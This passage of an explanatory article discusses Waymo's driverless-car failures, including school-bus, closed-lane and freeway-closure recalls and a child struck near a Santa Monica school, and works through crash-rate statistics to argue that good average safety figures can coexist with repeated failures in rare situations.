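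The school-bus fault described in the recall is the clearest case for a specialist module. Once a car has stopped for a bus with flashing lights, a separate module could hold it there until the lights go off and the arm folds back, whatever the rest of the software predicts. Waymo's remedy had a similar purpose, since it stopped the software from giving avoiding delay a higher priority than staying stopped for the bus. A module for reading bus signals might also have made it unnecessary to ask the remote assistant on 12 January. In Atlanta, it could not have read the lights because the sensors couldn't detect them, but it could have treated a stopped school bus as loading until the sensors showed otherwise.

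A module of this kind would also help with the police officer, by keeping the signal to stop in force until the officer gives another. It would need a way to end the wait, because an officer may walk away without signaling again.

A specialist can help with closed lanes only when the car enters one because it did not recognise the closure. If the car recognised the cones and still drove between them to avoid something else, the specialist's output would make no difference unless it could override the part that plans the path. Letting it always override would create another danger, because a car sometimes has to enter a closed lane to avoid a crash. Similarly, in the flood case the detector worked, but the car lacked a rule to stop for water of unknown depth.

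### Good averages and repeated failures

A driverless car can read a scene correctly and still hit someone. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour, which would have meant at least five times the impact energy. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have behaved differently so close to a school at arrival time. A careful driver might have expected children there and driven more slowly.

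Single events like this one can't settle whether driverless cars are safer than people, so the comparison needs crash rates. Waymo's reported figures imply the numbers below, over 271.3 million miles for all injury crashes and about 221 million for serious ones. If crashes occur independently, the number of them follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the 95% confidence intervals in the last column:

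| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury | about 3 | about 50 | 94% | 82% to 99% |

The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty about the figure for human drivers, which depends on matching the roads and estimating how many crashes people fail to report. The underlying numbers also come from Waymo, but the insurers' study broadly agrees with them. NPR notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. NPR also reports Waymo's figure of 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, a type of crash that matters especially for perception.

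Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who would cause only about three over the same distance at the national rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths over that distance and a 20% chance of causing at most one. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of causing at least one. A single death would therefore be weak evidence either way. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's city fleet because it includes rural roads, where Waymo hardly drives.

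The reduction in injuries is large and well supported, and it is compatible with the recalls. Waymo's cars entered closed freeways 13 times in April and May, during a quarter in which they drove about 50 million miles and, at their usual rate, would have had about 33 injury crashes. None of the 13 entries led to a collision, so they did not affect the crash rate. Even if one entry in 20 had caused an injury crash, the rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles.

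An invented example shows how much the average and the rare situation can differ in injury crashes per million miles.

| | Share of miles | Driverless cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.99% | 0.60 | 3.77 |
| One rare situation | 0.01% | 700 | 20 |
| All miles | 100% | 0.67 | 3.77 |

In this example, driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but 35 times as many in the rare situation. Driving more miles with the same mix of situations would make the overall figure more certain without changing the figure for the rare situation.

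The dates of the freeway entries suggest that they were reproducible failures rather than chance errors. Of the 13 entries, five happened in Phoenix on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. If the entries had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the probability of seven or more on a particular day would have been less than one in ten million.

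Because the cars share software, a company can also correct them all at once, as Waymo did within two weeks in November 2025. The shared software had also spread the school-bus fault through the fleet that September. Years of good crash statistics had not revealed the fault, because they came from cars running earlier versions of the software.

When the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways, it still allowed them on ordinary streets and did not dispute the company's average safety record. It was concerned about people working behind the cones, whose risk depends almost entirely on how a car behaves at a closed lane.
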